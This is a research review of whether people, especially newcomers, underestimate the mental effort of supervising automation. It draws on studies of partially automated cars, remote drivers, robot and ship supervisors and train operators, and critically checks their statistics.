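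Heikoop and colleagues (2017) found almost the opposite with professional drivers who had never used automated steering. After half an hour of practice on a test track, the drivers used a Tesla to follow another car on a motorway. They rated the workload at only 19% on average, and their ratings fell during the trip. They were new to the automation but very experienced at driving, so they may have judged the situation correctly. The situation was also undemanding because they had a car to follow.

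Newcomers in simulators usually report that automation makes driving easier. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) reviewed 32 studies, most of which used simulators, and found that effort ratings were on average 13.5% lower for systems requiring constant supervision than for driving by hand. Stapel and colleagues suspect that their newcomers reported no such relief because a real motorway feels riskier than a simulator. Their newcomers trusted the automation less than the owners did.

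These results make it hard to say how demanding newcomers in general think supervising is. After their first drive, they may rate it as harder than driving, equally hard or much easier, depending on the system, the road and whether a mistake could hurt them. Someone trained in a simulator may therefore be more likely to underestimate the effort than someone who starts in real traffic.

### Following the same drivers for weeks

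Comparing owners with newcomers doesn't show whether experience changed the owners or whether they were different to begin with. Researchers can find out by testing the same people twice. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), 30 people with no experience of automated steering and speed control took home a car that had it and drove it to work for six to eight weeks. The researchers assigned the Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan cars, so the participants had not bought the system they were judging.

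Before and after this period, the researchers took each driver onto two motorways near Salt Lake City. One was straight and busy, with five lanes in each direction. The other wound through the mountains and had two or three. The participants drove both roads by hand and with automation while doing a detection-response task, with vibrations on the forearm as the signal. The average response times were:

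| Road and mode | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, by hand | 431 ms | 419 ms |
| Straight road, with automation | 476 ms | 439 ms |
| Mountain road, by hand | 435 ms | 434 ms |
| Mountain road, with automation | 483 ms | 479 ms |

Automation slowed responses by about 40 milliseconds overall, nearly the same as the 38 milliseconds in the Dutch experiment. The drivers also missed slightly more of the signals with automation. The second study had more people, different cars and a vibration instead of a sound, so the similar result makes it less likely that the Dutch slowdown was a fluke of one small sample.

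After drivers had commuted with the system for at least six weeks, the slowdown caused by automation shrank from 45 to 20 milliseconds on the straight road, but only from 48 to 45 milliseconds on the mountain road. Supervising the system through bends therefore still took about as much spare capacity as it had at the start.

In surveys during the same weeks, the drivers said that automation made driving less stressful and more enjoyable, and they reported greater benefits over time. They also became more comfortable letting their minds wander. If their sense of effort fell along with their stress, experience would have widened the gap between perceived and measured load on the mountain road, much as the Dutch comparison suggests. On the straight road, their measured load fell too, so drivers who felt that the work had become easier would have been at least partly right.

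This is weaker evidence than a workload rating from each test drive would be, because stress and enjoyment are not the same as mental effort. The surveys also covered the drivers' general experience with the car, whereas the response times came from particular stretches of road.

The improvement on the straight road also has two possible explanations. Drivers may have learned to monitor more efficiently, for example by finding out which situations the car handled badly, or they may have monitored less. Strayer and colleagues favour the second explanation. In their interpretation, the cars issued more warnings as drivers gained experience because the drivers' monitoring had become more relaxed. On that view, newcomers responded more slowly at the first session because they were concentrating hard on an unfamiliar system, and they later concentrated less.

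Other observations suggest that the drivers were less careless than they seemed. They used automation more than 70% of the time, but were less likely to use it when driving was more demanding, and they said they were aware of its risks. They did more unrelated activities as the weeks went on, both when using automation and when driving by hand. The researchers could compare the two because, according to *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, they told participants not to use automation on one day each week. The increase may only have been people getting used to the car or the cameras, rather than an effect of automation.

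The brain measurements did not show the extra load. Strayer and colleagues measured theta power at the front of the head, which is the strength of a slow brain rhythm and usually rises with mental effort. Theta power was higher when people drove than when they sat in a parked car, but it did not differ between automated and manual driving, before or after practice. Earlier road studies they cite also found no effect of automation on brain activity or heart rate.

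The brain signal may be too coarse to detect a change that adds only about 40 milliseconds to a response, or about a sixth of the standard deviation of individual responses. Alternatively, the detection-response task may measure something more specific than overall mental load, such as how readily people can turn their attention away from the road. If the brain signal were the criterion, newcomers who rate automated and manual driving as equally demanding would be correct, but the Dutch owners' much lower ratings would still be too low.

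The response-time results are also probably less certain than the analysis suggests. The statistical model accounted for some drivers being slower than others overall, but not for automation slowing some drivers more than others. With about 60,000 responses from only 30 people, that omission can make even a small difference look extremely reliable. The agreement with the Dutch result is a better reason to believe in the slowdown than the tiny p-values. No independent result supports the change with practice on one road.

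### Believing that one is aware

Drivers can also misjudge what their effort achieves. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator experiment by George Nasser, Ben Morrison and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia. Participants drove about six kilometres in automated or non-automated mode, rated their own situation awareness and encountered hazards along the way. Some hazards were predictable, such as a vehicle with its indicator on, and others were sudden, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

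Drivers in the automated condition rated their situation awareness higher than manual drivers did, but they travelled further before reacting to both kinds of hazard. Nasser attributes this to drivers paying less attention when the car takes control and they come to trust it. The researchers concluded that drivers in the automated condition overestimated their awareness and their readiness to respond.

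A slow reaction does not prove poor awareness. Someone supervising an automated car may see a pedestrian immediately but wait to find out whether the car will brake, or need time to get their hands and feet back to the controls. Either delay would show that the driver was less ready to act. Drivers who do not have to steer may also see more of their surroundings, which would explain their higher ratings. Stopping the simulator and asking drivers what was on the road would separate what they had noticed from how quickly they acted.

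The university's account omits the number of participants and the size of the differences, so readers cannot tell from it whether the misjudgement was large enough to matter on a real road. The result supports the idea that drivers overestimate how well they understand the situation when a car drives itself. However, the account reports no comparison between newcomers and experienced users of automation, so it does not show which group overestimates more.

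How aware drivers feel and how much effort they think watching takes are different judgements, but one may affect the other. In the Dutch experiment, the researchers kept reminding drivers to pay attention, so even owners who found the work easy had a reason to keep watching. Drivers on their own have to decide how closely to watch. If they feel fully aware of the traffic, they have little reason to look harder, and if they are wrong, they won't find out on an uneventful drive.

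## Do novice remote operators misjudge the task more than experts?

No study seems to have directly tested whether novice remote operators underestimate the mental effort of supervision more than experts do. Such a study would need workload ratings from both groups and a criterion to check them against, as the Dutch motorway experiment had for drivers. Studies of remote work usually meet only some of these requirements. Some compare novices with experts but don't check whether either group judged the effort correctly, and others report how hard experienced operators find the work but include no novices.

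The opening of *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* has the wording closest to the claim. It argues that people have usually focused on the perceived benefits of automation, such as faster travel, easier production and safer cars, and that these advances hide how automation changes human work instead of replacing it. This is a general observation about people, including system designers, who often fail to anticipate the changes. It is not an experimental result and does not compare novices with experts.

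### Supervising a robot in a tunnel

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing how novices and experts judge themselves. In the study, 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. The robot had to cover as much ground as possible within a time limit, but it could get stuck, struggle on slopes or waste time in places it had already explored. Participants saw camera images, status messages and a map that grew as the robot moved. When they thought the robot needed help, they could place a waypoint, a spot on the map for it to drive to, but only once in each tunnel.

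The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so all participants watched the same events until they intervened. Each recording included a planned failure, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow passage or at a dead end. The baseline for intervening was the moment the robot had been stuck for 10 seconds. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant placed a waypoint, and the researchers later ran it forward to measure how much ground the robot would have covered as a result.

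The participants were staff and PhD students at Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Eleven were novices with little or no experience of AI, robotics or similar simulations. Another 11, the intermediates, knew something about AI and robotics but had never used this simulator. The remaining five were experts with substantial experience of the simulator or of AI and robotics. The study therefore mainly compares levels of automation experience, although some of the experts had probably also supervised robots.

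Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediates and experts, and their timing varied less. They reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping or getting close to a wall. Intermediates and experts waited until nearer the planned failure, which gave the robot more time to solve the problem on its own. One expert thought afterwards that the robot might have recovered if they had been even more patient, while one novice thought they "could have intervened quicker".

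Jiang and colleagues asked participants to rate each of their own interventions as early, timely or late. Comparing those ratings with the baseline would show how well each group judged its own timing, but the researchers report only a few individual comments.

Novices' interventions were not reliably better than leaving the robot alone (p = 0.13), and some reduced the area it covered. The robot covered more ground after interventions by intermediates and experts. In one tunnel, however, it did better alone than with human help. It had no serious difficulty there until late in the run, when it chose a long, already explored tunnel instead of a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this.

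The more experienced groups' advantage is less certain than the reported statistics make it seem. Jiang and colleagues give p-values below 0.001 for the differences in area covered between novices and each of the other two groups, but their overall test gave an F of only 2.97 (p = 0.036). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and 2.97 is too small for any two groups in the same analysis to differ that reliably.

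The timing analysis also appears to treat the 108 interventions as if 108 different people had made them, although 27 people made four each. One person's four decisions are likely to resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than decisions by four different people.

### How confident were the novices?

Participants also rated their confidence in their interventions, from 1 (not confident at all) to 10 (extremely confident). Eight of the 27 ratings are missing because people didn't complete the questionnaire.

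| Group | Participants | Ratings reported | Mean confidence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 11 | 7 | 7.0 | 1.41 |
| Intermediates | 11 | 7 | 4.17 | 1.47 |
| Experts | 5 | 5 | 6.8 | 1.10 |

Novices were about as confident as experts, but their interventions were less effective. Jiang and colleagues suggest that novices may overestimate their abilities, while intermediates are more aware of their limitations.

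Intermediates may also have been too modest. Their interventions helped the robot nearly as much as the experts' did, yet their confidence was more than two and a half points lower. A confidence rating cannot be converted into an area of tunnel, so neither 7.0 nor 4.17 is wrong in itself. But the groups' order in confidence did not match their order in performance, since the people who helped the robot least were among the most confident.

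Jiang and colleagues report an F of 23.29 for the differences in confidence, but their published means and standard deviations give an F of about 9.0, with a p-value of about 0.002. This F is the ratio of the variation per degree of freedom between the groups, about 16.7, to that within them, about 1.86.

The number of intermediates also seems to be wrong. Seven whole-number ratings cannot average 4.17, but six ratings that add up to 25 can. With six intermediates, F would be about 8.2. Jiang and colleagues' p-values for pairs of groups also fit an F of 8 or 9 much better than one of 23. The intermediates still appear less confident than the others, but the evidence is weaker than the printed F implies.

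The bigger problem for the claim about novices and experts is that only seven novices and five experts gave ratings. The data are compatible with novices being anywhere from about 1.5 points less confident than experts to 1.9 points more. The missing ratings could also matter, because all the experts answered but four of the 11 novices did not. If those four had each given a rating of 4, the novices' mean would have dropped from 7.0 to 5.9, below the experts' mean.

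The design may have inflated novices' confidence too. Because the simulation stopped at the waypoint, participants never saw whether their intervention had worked. Experts could draw on past experience of how robots behave after being redirected, while novices had only an instructional video, a practice session and a quiz with feedback. In a real control room, an operator whose intervention failed would soon see that the robot was still stuck, and might become less sure of the next decision.

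Jiang and colleagues connect their result with earlier work by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) on robots that report their expected performance on a task. According to Jiang and colleagues, these reports led to problems with trust and performance when the robot didn't account for the operator's expertise, especially with novices, who ignored the robot's stated confidence. Jiang and colleagues describe this as overconfidence, but novices may also ignore such a report because they don't know what it means or how often it is right.

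### Why overconfidence is not the same as underestimating effort

An overconfident novice may still know the task is demanding. She might rate the mental demand of watching the robot at 80 out of 100, feel confident because she concentrated hard, and then send the robot into a dead end.

An experienced operator could make the opposite mistake. He might correctly predict that he will notice nine failures out of ten, but rate the mental demand at 30 while responding much more slowly to a second task. The slower responses could mean that he underestimated his effort.

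Jiang and colleagues asked participants how challenging they found the task, which is much more relevant to the claim than confidence is. However, they do not report the answers by group, and they had no measure of mental load to compare the answers with.

Overconfidence and underestimation could still have a common cause. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates directed the robot into a narrow passage because they didn't recognise the difficulty. Someone who doesn't see a problem has less to think about, so the same oversight could make a novice both confident and likely to find the task easy. But intermediates made the same mistake and were the least confident group, so overlooking part of the task doesn't necessarily make people confident.

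Participants' preferences are weak evidence against the claim. Most wanted the robot to ask for help instead of having to notice for themselves that it was in trouble. Jiang and colleagues describe this preference as particularly strong among novices, although expertise had no statistically significant effect. If novices thought that watching for trouble took little effort, they would have less reason to want the robot to do it for them. But they may have found watching easy and still wanted the robot to ask, because they were unsure what a failure looks like.

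### Gamers and navigators supervising ships

In *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships*, Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues (2023) measured workload itself in two simulation exercises, with gamers as the novices and ship's navigators as the experts. They found that workload was higher with three ships than with one. Some display designs were particularly challenging for novices, and the choice of design also affected how well navigators understood the situation.

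The higher workload with three ships suggests that participants noticed at least some of the extra demand, but doesn't show whether they noticed all of it. The abstract gives no separate ratings for gamers and navigators, so we can't tell from it which group found the work harder.

Separate ratings would also need careful interpretation, since the same work can take more effort from a novice. But if gamers rated supervision as easier while struggling with the displays, they might be underestimating the effort. A gamer might also find one screen confusing and another clear, and so could give very different but accurate ratings for supervising the same three ships.

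*EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations* compares operators' brain signals with their ratings, but its abstract does not report differences by experience. Stress levels changed significantly when each operator was responsible for more ships and when the ships were in harsh weather, but not when operators used the radio or when there was a risk of an accident. Brain signals and ratings were highly correlated, which suggests that the ratings followed changes in load but does not show whether they were high enough.

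Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested how well 32 gamers and navigators intervened. Participants monitored one or three simulated vessels for 5 or 30 minutes before a problem occurred. Each participant dealt with a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to them, and then a takeover, in which they had to detect the event themselves. They had 20 or 60 seconds to act. Some also had a decision support system, software that helps an operator choose what to do.

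Gamers and navigators both had skills that transferred to the task, and neither group outperformed the other. Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels, had little time or had no decision support. How long they monitored affected their boredom but had only minor effects on their performance.

The study could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. If half the participants were gamers, each group had 16 people. A comparison of that size can reliably detect only a large difference, of about one standard deviation or more.

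Equal performance doesn't imply equal effort either, since gamers might have worked much harder than navigators, or the other way round. It also doesn't show what either group had expected the work to be like. The finding about boredom suggests how a newcomer could underestimate the work, because someone who is bored for half an hour and then handles a problem well has little reason to think that monitoring is difficult. But half an hour is roughly the limit that Bainbridge gave for effective visual attention when very little happens, and a shift lasts much longer.

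The navigators in both studies counted as experts because they had task experience, but they did not necessarily have supervision experience. Neither study shows whether months of supervising ships would make gamers or navigators better at judging the effort involved.

### What operators say about the work

People who already operate vehicles remotely do not usually describe the work as easy. In *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 people from five companies whose main job was remote driving. Eleven said it was more stressful than driving from inside the vehicle, and none said it was less stressful. The researchers also interviewed four remote operators, one of whom estimated that 100 kilometres of remote driving in a dense environment felt like driving 1,000 kilometres at ten times the speed. Fatigue seemed to lessen with experience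 but remained high.

These answers don't show that novices would expect the work to be easier. Stress also has causes other than mental effort. Some drivers worried that an accident would harm their company and the whole industry. They were also steering continuously rather than monitoring a vehicle that drives itself. When the interviewers raised the risk of feeling disengaged, one driver replied, "We don't have that sensation. Ever." A supervisor watching an uneventful screen might answer differently.

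The drivers disagreed about how long it took to adapt to the delay between the vehicle and the screen. Some felt they had adapted after one or two drives, while others needed six to eight weeks or a couple of months. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) found that safety drivers had to intervene significantly more often when the remote driver had less than 200 kilometres of practice. Two one-hour drives at 25 kilometres per hour cover only 50 kilometres. Drivers might therefore feel adapted long before they can drive safely, although getting used to the delay is only one part of driving well.

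The less experienced drivers in that study reported that their reactions were often imprecise, which led to more interventions by the safety driver. Experienced drivers thought they needed extra mental effort to keep the vehicle under control. This would support the claim if novices had seen no need for that effort, but their comments suggest that they knew the task was hard.

Experienced drone operators can also find supervision exhausting. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues asked five military operators with four to seven years of experience to monitor the technical condition of five simulated aircraft. The operators could open the data for only one aircraft at a time and had to compare each value with a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took about five minutes, so a full round took about 25. They took an average of 13 minutes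 to find the source of a fault. Within an hour they described the work as difficult and exhausting and could not imagine supervising a sixth aircraft.

The researchers then displayed the data for all the aircraft together and added markers showing whether each value was normal. Checking one aircraft now took two minutes, and operators detected most faults within about five seconds. The same five operators then supervised ten aircraft with similar results.

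The researchers had changed the task, so the operators had not misjudged the original version. But they would have misjudged the demand of the new version if they had relied on their experience with the old one. Someone who had trained only with the improved display could make the opposite error and expect five aircraft and a paper checklist to be easy. Supervision experience may therefore improve judgements about a familiar system but not about an unfamiliar one.

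Operators in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* also often described supervision as mentally demanding and sometimes stressful. Yet the paper cites evidence that partial automation impairs drivers' situation awareness and their ability to take over, and that drivers often don't recognise this. A person can know that supervising takes effort without noticing that their attention has slipped.

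Experience with automation doesn't always make supervision feel easy. Tesla users interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* reported less physical and mental workload with Autopilot but more with the test version of Full Self-Driving, because they had to supervise it constantly and be ready for it to make a mistake at the worst moment. Their answers suggest that the workload people report depends on how often the system needs their help. These users were early adopters with strong technical backgrounds, so others might have found supervising Full Self-Driving harder still.

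### What newcomers expect

The claim is partly about expectations, so people who haven't yet supervised automation are especially relevant. *It's not just a matter of getting technology into buses* describes how working bus drivers imagined their jobs with automated buses. They thought supervising the system and taking back control when necessary could be challenging. They had plenty of driving experience but had never supervised an automated bus, so if the claim applied to them, they should have expected the work to be easy.

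However, bus drivers may not be typical newcomers. They know how unpredictable city traffic is, and they may be wary of technology that could change or replace their jobs. Someone who applies to work in a control centre because they like automation might be more optimistic. The drivers also gave general impressions rather than numerical forecasts, so nobody can compare their expectations with ratings from later shifts.

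Newcomers who consider only the driving that automation saves could also overlook the work it creates for other people. In its *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), Europe's Rail describes how automatic train operation (ATO) shifts staff towards monitoring, which exposes them to boredom, fatigue and too little activity. In a simulation in the Netherlands, automation increased the workload of traffic and network controllers because its information did not fit well with their existing systems and procedures.

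People can also notice that a task has become harder but blame the wrong cause. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) is about whether remote drivers know how much delay there is, not how experienced they are. In three simulator experiments, 88 of the 114 participants drove unaware that the researchers were changing the delay between laps. Only three of them explicitly mentioned a change in delay, and two of the three competed in online racing.

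Some of the others thought the brakes had become stiffer or the steering more sensitive. Participants who had the longest delay at the end tended to blame their performance on tiredness. Those whose delay became shorter tended to think they had learned to control the vehicle better. The unaware drivers still adapted their driving about as well as those who knew the delay.

A new supervisor could make the same kind of mistake. She might finish a shift exhausted, rate its workload as high and blame a bad night's sleep. Her rating would be accurate, but she would underestimate the workload of the next shift. Researchers would discover this only if they asked her for a forecast as well as a rating.

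The table compares the studies by the kind of experience they examined and the criterion they used. "None" in the experience column means the reported results do not compare people with different levels of experience.

| Study | Experience compared | Criterion | Direction of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Mainly automation experience | Area covered after an intervention | Suggests overconfident novices; does not test effort |
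| Conlon and colleagues, as described by Jiang and colleagues | Expertise in operating robots | Performance | Suggests overconfident novices; does not test effort |
| Kaarstad and colleagues | Task experience: gamers and navigators | No check on the accuracy of ratings reported | Some displays harder for novices; underestimation unclear |
| Veitch and colleagues | Task experience: gamers and navigators | Performance when intervening | Neither group better; does not test judgements of effort |
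| *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations* | None | Brain signals | Ratings followed load |
| Hardin and colleagues | None; all worked as remote drivers | None | Most found remote driving more stressful |
| *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* | Practice in remote driving | Safety drivers' interventions | Novices performed worse but noticed their imprecise reactions |
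| Porat and colleagues | None; all were experienced drone operators | Time to check aircraft and find faults | Experts found manual supervision exhausting |
| *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* | None | None | Operators often described supervision as demanding |
| *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* | None; all used the automation | None | Less workload with one system, more with another |
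| *It's not just a matter of getting technology into buses* | None; all had task experience | None | Against the claim: drivers expected supervision to be challenging |
| Europe's Rail | None | None for judgements of effort | Workload rose for rail controllers |
| Jernberg and Andersson | Knowledge of the delay, not experience | Actual delay and driving performance | Unaware drivers often blamed the wrong cause |

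## Why would the benefits of automation hide the effort of supervising it?

If inexperienced operators do underestimate the effort of supervising automation, the benefits they see in it may not be the cause. The benefits could also hide the effort in several ways, which should differ in which operators they mislead and for how long.

### Subtracting the automated work

People may subtract the work that automation takes over but forget to add the effort of monitoring it. Suppose that steering a ship by hand puts a mental load of 60 out of 100 on the operator. Automation removes 40, but monitoring adds 35, so the operator expects a load of 20 and experiences 55. Real demands don't add up this neatly, because watching and steering draw partly on the same mental resources.

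This mistake rests on what researchers call the substitution myth, the idea that a machine can take over part of a person's job and leave the rest unchanged. Gouraud and colleagues attribute this belief to designers rather than operators, but Mark Young, an inspector at the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, thinks it comes easily to anyone. In the European Union Agency for Railways' *Automation and mental workload*, he imagines a driver trying a car's autopilot for the first time and expecting to relax. The driver has to keep hold of the wheel, watch the road and work out from one small icon what the system is doing, and is surprised that this feels harder than driving. Because the example is imagined, it isn't evidence that drivers make this mistake.

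If people do make this mistake, it doesn't depend on how much benefit they see. The table varies the invented example but keeps the manual load at 60 and the monitoring load at 35.

| Case | Automation removes | Operator thinks it removes | Expected load | Actual load | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large benefit, judged correctly | 40 | 40 | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Small benefit, judged correctly | 20 | 20 | 40 | 75 | 35 |
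| Large benefit, exaggerated | 40 | 50 | 10 | 55 | 45 |

When operators judge the benefit correctly, their error is always 35, the effort of the monitoring they forgot, so a sceptic who forgets the monitoring is as wrong as an enthusiast. The benefits themselves cause the error only if operators exaggerate them or are so taken with them that they forget the monitoring.

Subtraction should mislead people most before their first shift. An operator who expects 20 but experiences 55 has little reason to expect 20 again. Subtraction could therefore explain a newcomer's poor forecast, but not the low ratings from the Tesla owners in the Dutch motorway experiment, because they used Autopilot regularly and gave their ratings after driving with it. It also doesn't fit the bus drivers who expected supervising an automated bus to be challenging, since they had thought of the added work without ever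 having done it.

People can also misjudge how hard a task is to do by hand if they first watch automation do it. Driggs (2023), in *Judgments of difficulty in the presence of automation*, had 80 people alternate between searching a display for a target and watching automation do the same search. After each of 280 trials, they judged whether it had been easier or harder than before. Those who started by watching the automation judged the task to be easier than those who started by searching, even when they later searched themselves, and their judgements of difficulty never rose to the same level.

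In the ship example, a trainee who has only watched the automation steer might put the manual load at 45 instead of 60. After subtracting 40, she would expect a load of 5. A navigator who has steered for years would be less likely to make that mistake. But Driggs's participants judged the difficulty of the search, not of checking the automation for errors, so the result bears only on estimates of the manual load.

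### Trust and perceived safety

The benefits might also make supervision feel easier while people are doing it. Someone who believes a car detects hazards sooner than they do has less reason to worry about missing one, and worry is part of what makes driving tiring. Trusting the car could therefore lower their workload rating even if monitoring it takes just as much thought.

*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* gives the most detailed picture of this. Between March and July 2024, the researchers interviewed 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving by video for 45 to 60 minutes each. They recruited them through social media, direct approaches and referrals. All had used the system for at least six months, and 15 were in the highest category of use, 90% or more.

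The researchers wanted to know what makes such drivers vulnerable, not how hard they work. They coded three transcripts to develop their categories, then revised the categories and recoded all 17. The final scheme separated the drivers' feelings about the system, the practical work of supervising it, and the guidance they received.

Many drivers felt the system reduced their mental effort, and several gave reasons to trust it. One recalled a storm in which they could barely see through the windscreen but the car "saw everything and drove perfectly". The same driver believed the system had saved them by swerving away from a car that ran a red light. Another noticed that the car slowed for pedestrians the driver had not yet seen. Drivers who described such experiences also said they felt more comfortable using the system, and long journeys felt "less draining".

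Yet these drivers still noticed the work of supervising. One called it "babysitting". Another had to watch both the traffic and the car's response to it, which felt like "almost 2 sets of drivers". A third, who had monitored aircraft systems, was always looking for a mistake. Drivers could feel both relief and strain because the relief came mainly on long, repetitive drives and the strain came from junctions, merges and sudden manoeuvres. Some used the system only on roads where they expected it to do well. If they found supervision easy there, their choice of roads may be the reason.

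Some of the relief may have come from paying less attention. One driver admitted to falling asleep for a few seconds on a motorway, and another described zoning out so completely that "you could not even remember that you're driving".

The interviews can't show whether trust makes supervision feel easier or easy drives build trust. The answers are also partly circular, because people see less work as one of the benefits of automation. A driver who names "less strain" as a benefit and then rates the workload as low has given the same answer twice. To separate trust from perceived workload, researchers would have to raise people's belief that the car is safe without suggesting anything about how much work it takes to supervise.

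If trust does cause people to underestimate the effort of supervising automation, experienced users should often underestimate it more, because trust tends to build as they drive without incident. The Dutch results fit this, since the owners trusted the automation more than the newcomers did and rated the work as much easier. If inexperienced operators were more prone to underestimating the effort, the newcomers should have given the lower ratings.

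Newcomers would be misled only if they already trusted the system when they started. Manufacturers may encourage that trust by presenting driver assistance as more autonomous than it is, which *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* calls "autonowashing". Ten of the 17 drivers named YouTube as a source of information. Such videos can impress newcomers, but they can also warn them. One driver valued online posts and videos for showing what to look out for.

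Trust can fall as well as rise. One driver felt that each software update meant relearning what the car could do. Another became more alert after an unexpected manoeuvre. An experienced user who has just had such a surprise may therefore judge the effort of supervising more accurately than one who has had months of smooth driving.

### Quiet shifts say little about failures

Automation that works well also gives its supervisors little chance to learn how much effort a failure would require. They may rate the effort of every quiet shift correctly and still underestimate the job, because they have not yet had to handle a failure, which is the hardest part.

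How long this lasts depends on how often the system fails. Suppose failures occur at random, once every 200 hours on average. An operator would have an 82% chance of having seen none after 40 hours, and a 14% chance after 400 hours. Most beginners on this system would therefore lack information that most veterans have, as the claim requires.

Even veteran operators are unlikely to see a very reliable system fail. Gouraud and colleagues discuss systems that fail once in ten million hours of use. Someone who operated one for 70,000 hours, roughly a full career, would have less than a 1% chance of seeing a failure. They report that operators of such systems tend to underestimate the possibility of errors and put less effort into monitoring because they feel that the system doesn't need it. Decades of this work could make operators more confident that it is easy without teaching them any more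 about the effort it requires.

An incident on the London Underground shows how much a rare event can differ from routine work. In automatic operation, the train drives itself between stations, and the operator works the doors, watches passengers get on and off, and starts the train. On 1 September 2018, an operator at Finchley Road had to deal with a door fault after what may have been a long period of very low workload. The operator bypassed the door safety system and departed, probably unaware that ten doorways were open. The train carried about 30 passengers and reached 62 kilometres per hour, but nobody was hurt.

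According to the European Union Agency for Railways, the investigation found that training had not adequately prepared operators for the sudden rise in workload of handling a fault under time pressure. Routine stops could not have prepared them either. The case does not show that the operator had expected the job to be easy, and knowing how hard it could be might not have helped without practice in handling the fault.

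Experiencing failures doesn't always make people raise their estimate of the effort involved. One of the Tesla drivers found that after a few takeovers "it wasn't as scary anymore", because they knew what to expect. That driver may have overestimated the demand at first, or may have become better at meeting it. A workload rating would look the same in either case. An operator who sees mild failures first could also conclude that all failures are manageable.

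Missing feedback explains why a newcomer's underestimate would persist, but not what causes it. A newcomer with no information about failures could just as well expect them to be terrifying. Believing that automation is beneficial might lead newcomers to expect failures to be manageable instead. If so, of two people with the same uneventful experience, the one who thinks more highly of the automation should predict a lower workload. Researchers could test this by asking both how much effort a failure would demand.

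### Blaming the wrong cause

Operators who do feel the strain may still blame something else, such as poor sleep, and so have no reason to revise their opinion of the work. On this account, their forecasts of effort could stay too low through many hard shifts, whereas under the subtraction account one or two hard shifts would correct them.

The best evidence that people misread the source of a difficulty comes from the experiments by Jernberg and Andersson in which most participants did not know that the video delay changed between laps. Participants in the simulators drove through a town and along a country road, with five hazards in each, such as a child running out from behind a bus. The shortest delay was 74 or 89 milliseconds, and the longest was 289. After every lap, participants completed the NASA-TLX workload scales and answered an open question about what had affected them most.

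Participants did not consistently complain more about the controls when the delay was longer. Some even thought their lap with the longest delay had been their best.

In a further experiment, 18 people drove a real vehicle on a test track from a laboratory 36 kilometres away, with a delay of up to 495 milliseconds. At the longest delay, most participants noticed a change, but some assumed the wind had picked up at the track.

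Some of the explanations were probably partly right, since a person on a final lap has been driving for a while and may well be tired, whatever the delay. However, participants whose delay kept falling had been driving just as long, and they tended to credit their improvement to learning. This difference suggests that the delay influenced how people felt about their driving, even when they didn't recognise it. Being asked repeatedly what had affected them may also have prompted people to look for a cause when they otherwise wouldn't have.

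Participants may have had little extra strain to explain. Those who were unaware of the changes did not consistently rate their workload or frustration higher at delays up to about 300 milliseconds, even when they felt less in control, and their driving hardly changed. At delays of about 500 milliseconds, preliminary results showed higher ratings for mental demand and effort, but by then most people had noticed a change.

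The participants were also steering continuously, not supervising an automated vehicle, and the researchers had hidden the cause of the difficulty from them. A supervisor knows she is monitoring automation, so she has a better chance of recognising that monitoring tires her. The experiments show that a remote driver can misjudge why driving feels different, but to support the claim they would also need to show that a favourable opinion of automation makes people look elsewhere for the cause.

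### Misjudging the benefit itself

Each of these explanations becomes more plausible if people are poor judges of what automation does for them. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025), from the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, discusses the suggestion that people make poor choices about when to use automation because they misjudge how difficult the task is. *Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams* (2025) links such choices to a known tendency for people to think they are better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones. This bias might lead them to keep too much of the easy work and hand over too much of the hard work to automation.

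Patton (2023) examined these choices in a doctoral thesis at Colorado State University, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. In one experiment, 50 people steered a ship on a screen and tried to identify one hostile ship among 5 to 20 others. They also had to say whether it was hunting their ship or copying its movements. They got both right 26% of the time on their own and 43% with an aid that highlighted suspicious ships.

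Participants then chose whether to turn the aid on. Those who had done badly alone were no more likely to use it (a correlation of 0.007). Those it had helped most were not reliably more likely to use it either (0.20). Patton suggests they may not have realised how much it improved their performance. They learned after each trial whether their answer was right, but not whether any mistake was theirs or the aid's.

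In a second experiment, Patton tried to change how difficult the task seemed without changing the task. One group saw two ships and then 15, while the other saw 28 and then 15. Patton expected the first group to find 15 ships harder and therefore use the aid more. But the groups rated 15 ships almost equally difficult (3.97 and 4.15 out of 5), with the first group's rating slightly lower. They also used the aid about equally often (73% and 80% of the time), and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.20).

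The experiment was also too small. Patton calculated that 88 people would give a 95% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, but comparing two separate groups takes about 88 people in each, even with a one-sided test. The 86 people in the analysis gave about a 65% chance with the usual two-sided test. Still, the contrast failed to change how difficult the task seemed, so a larger sample might only have confirmed that it had no effect.

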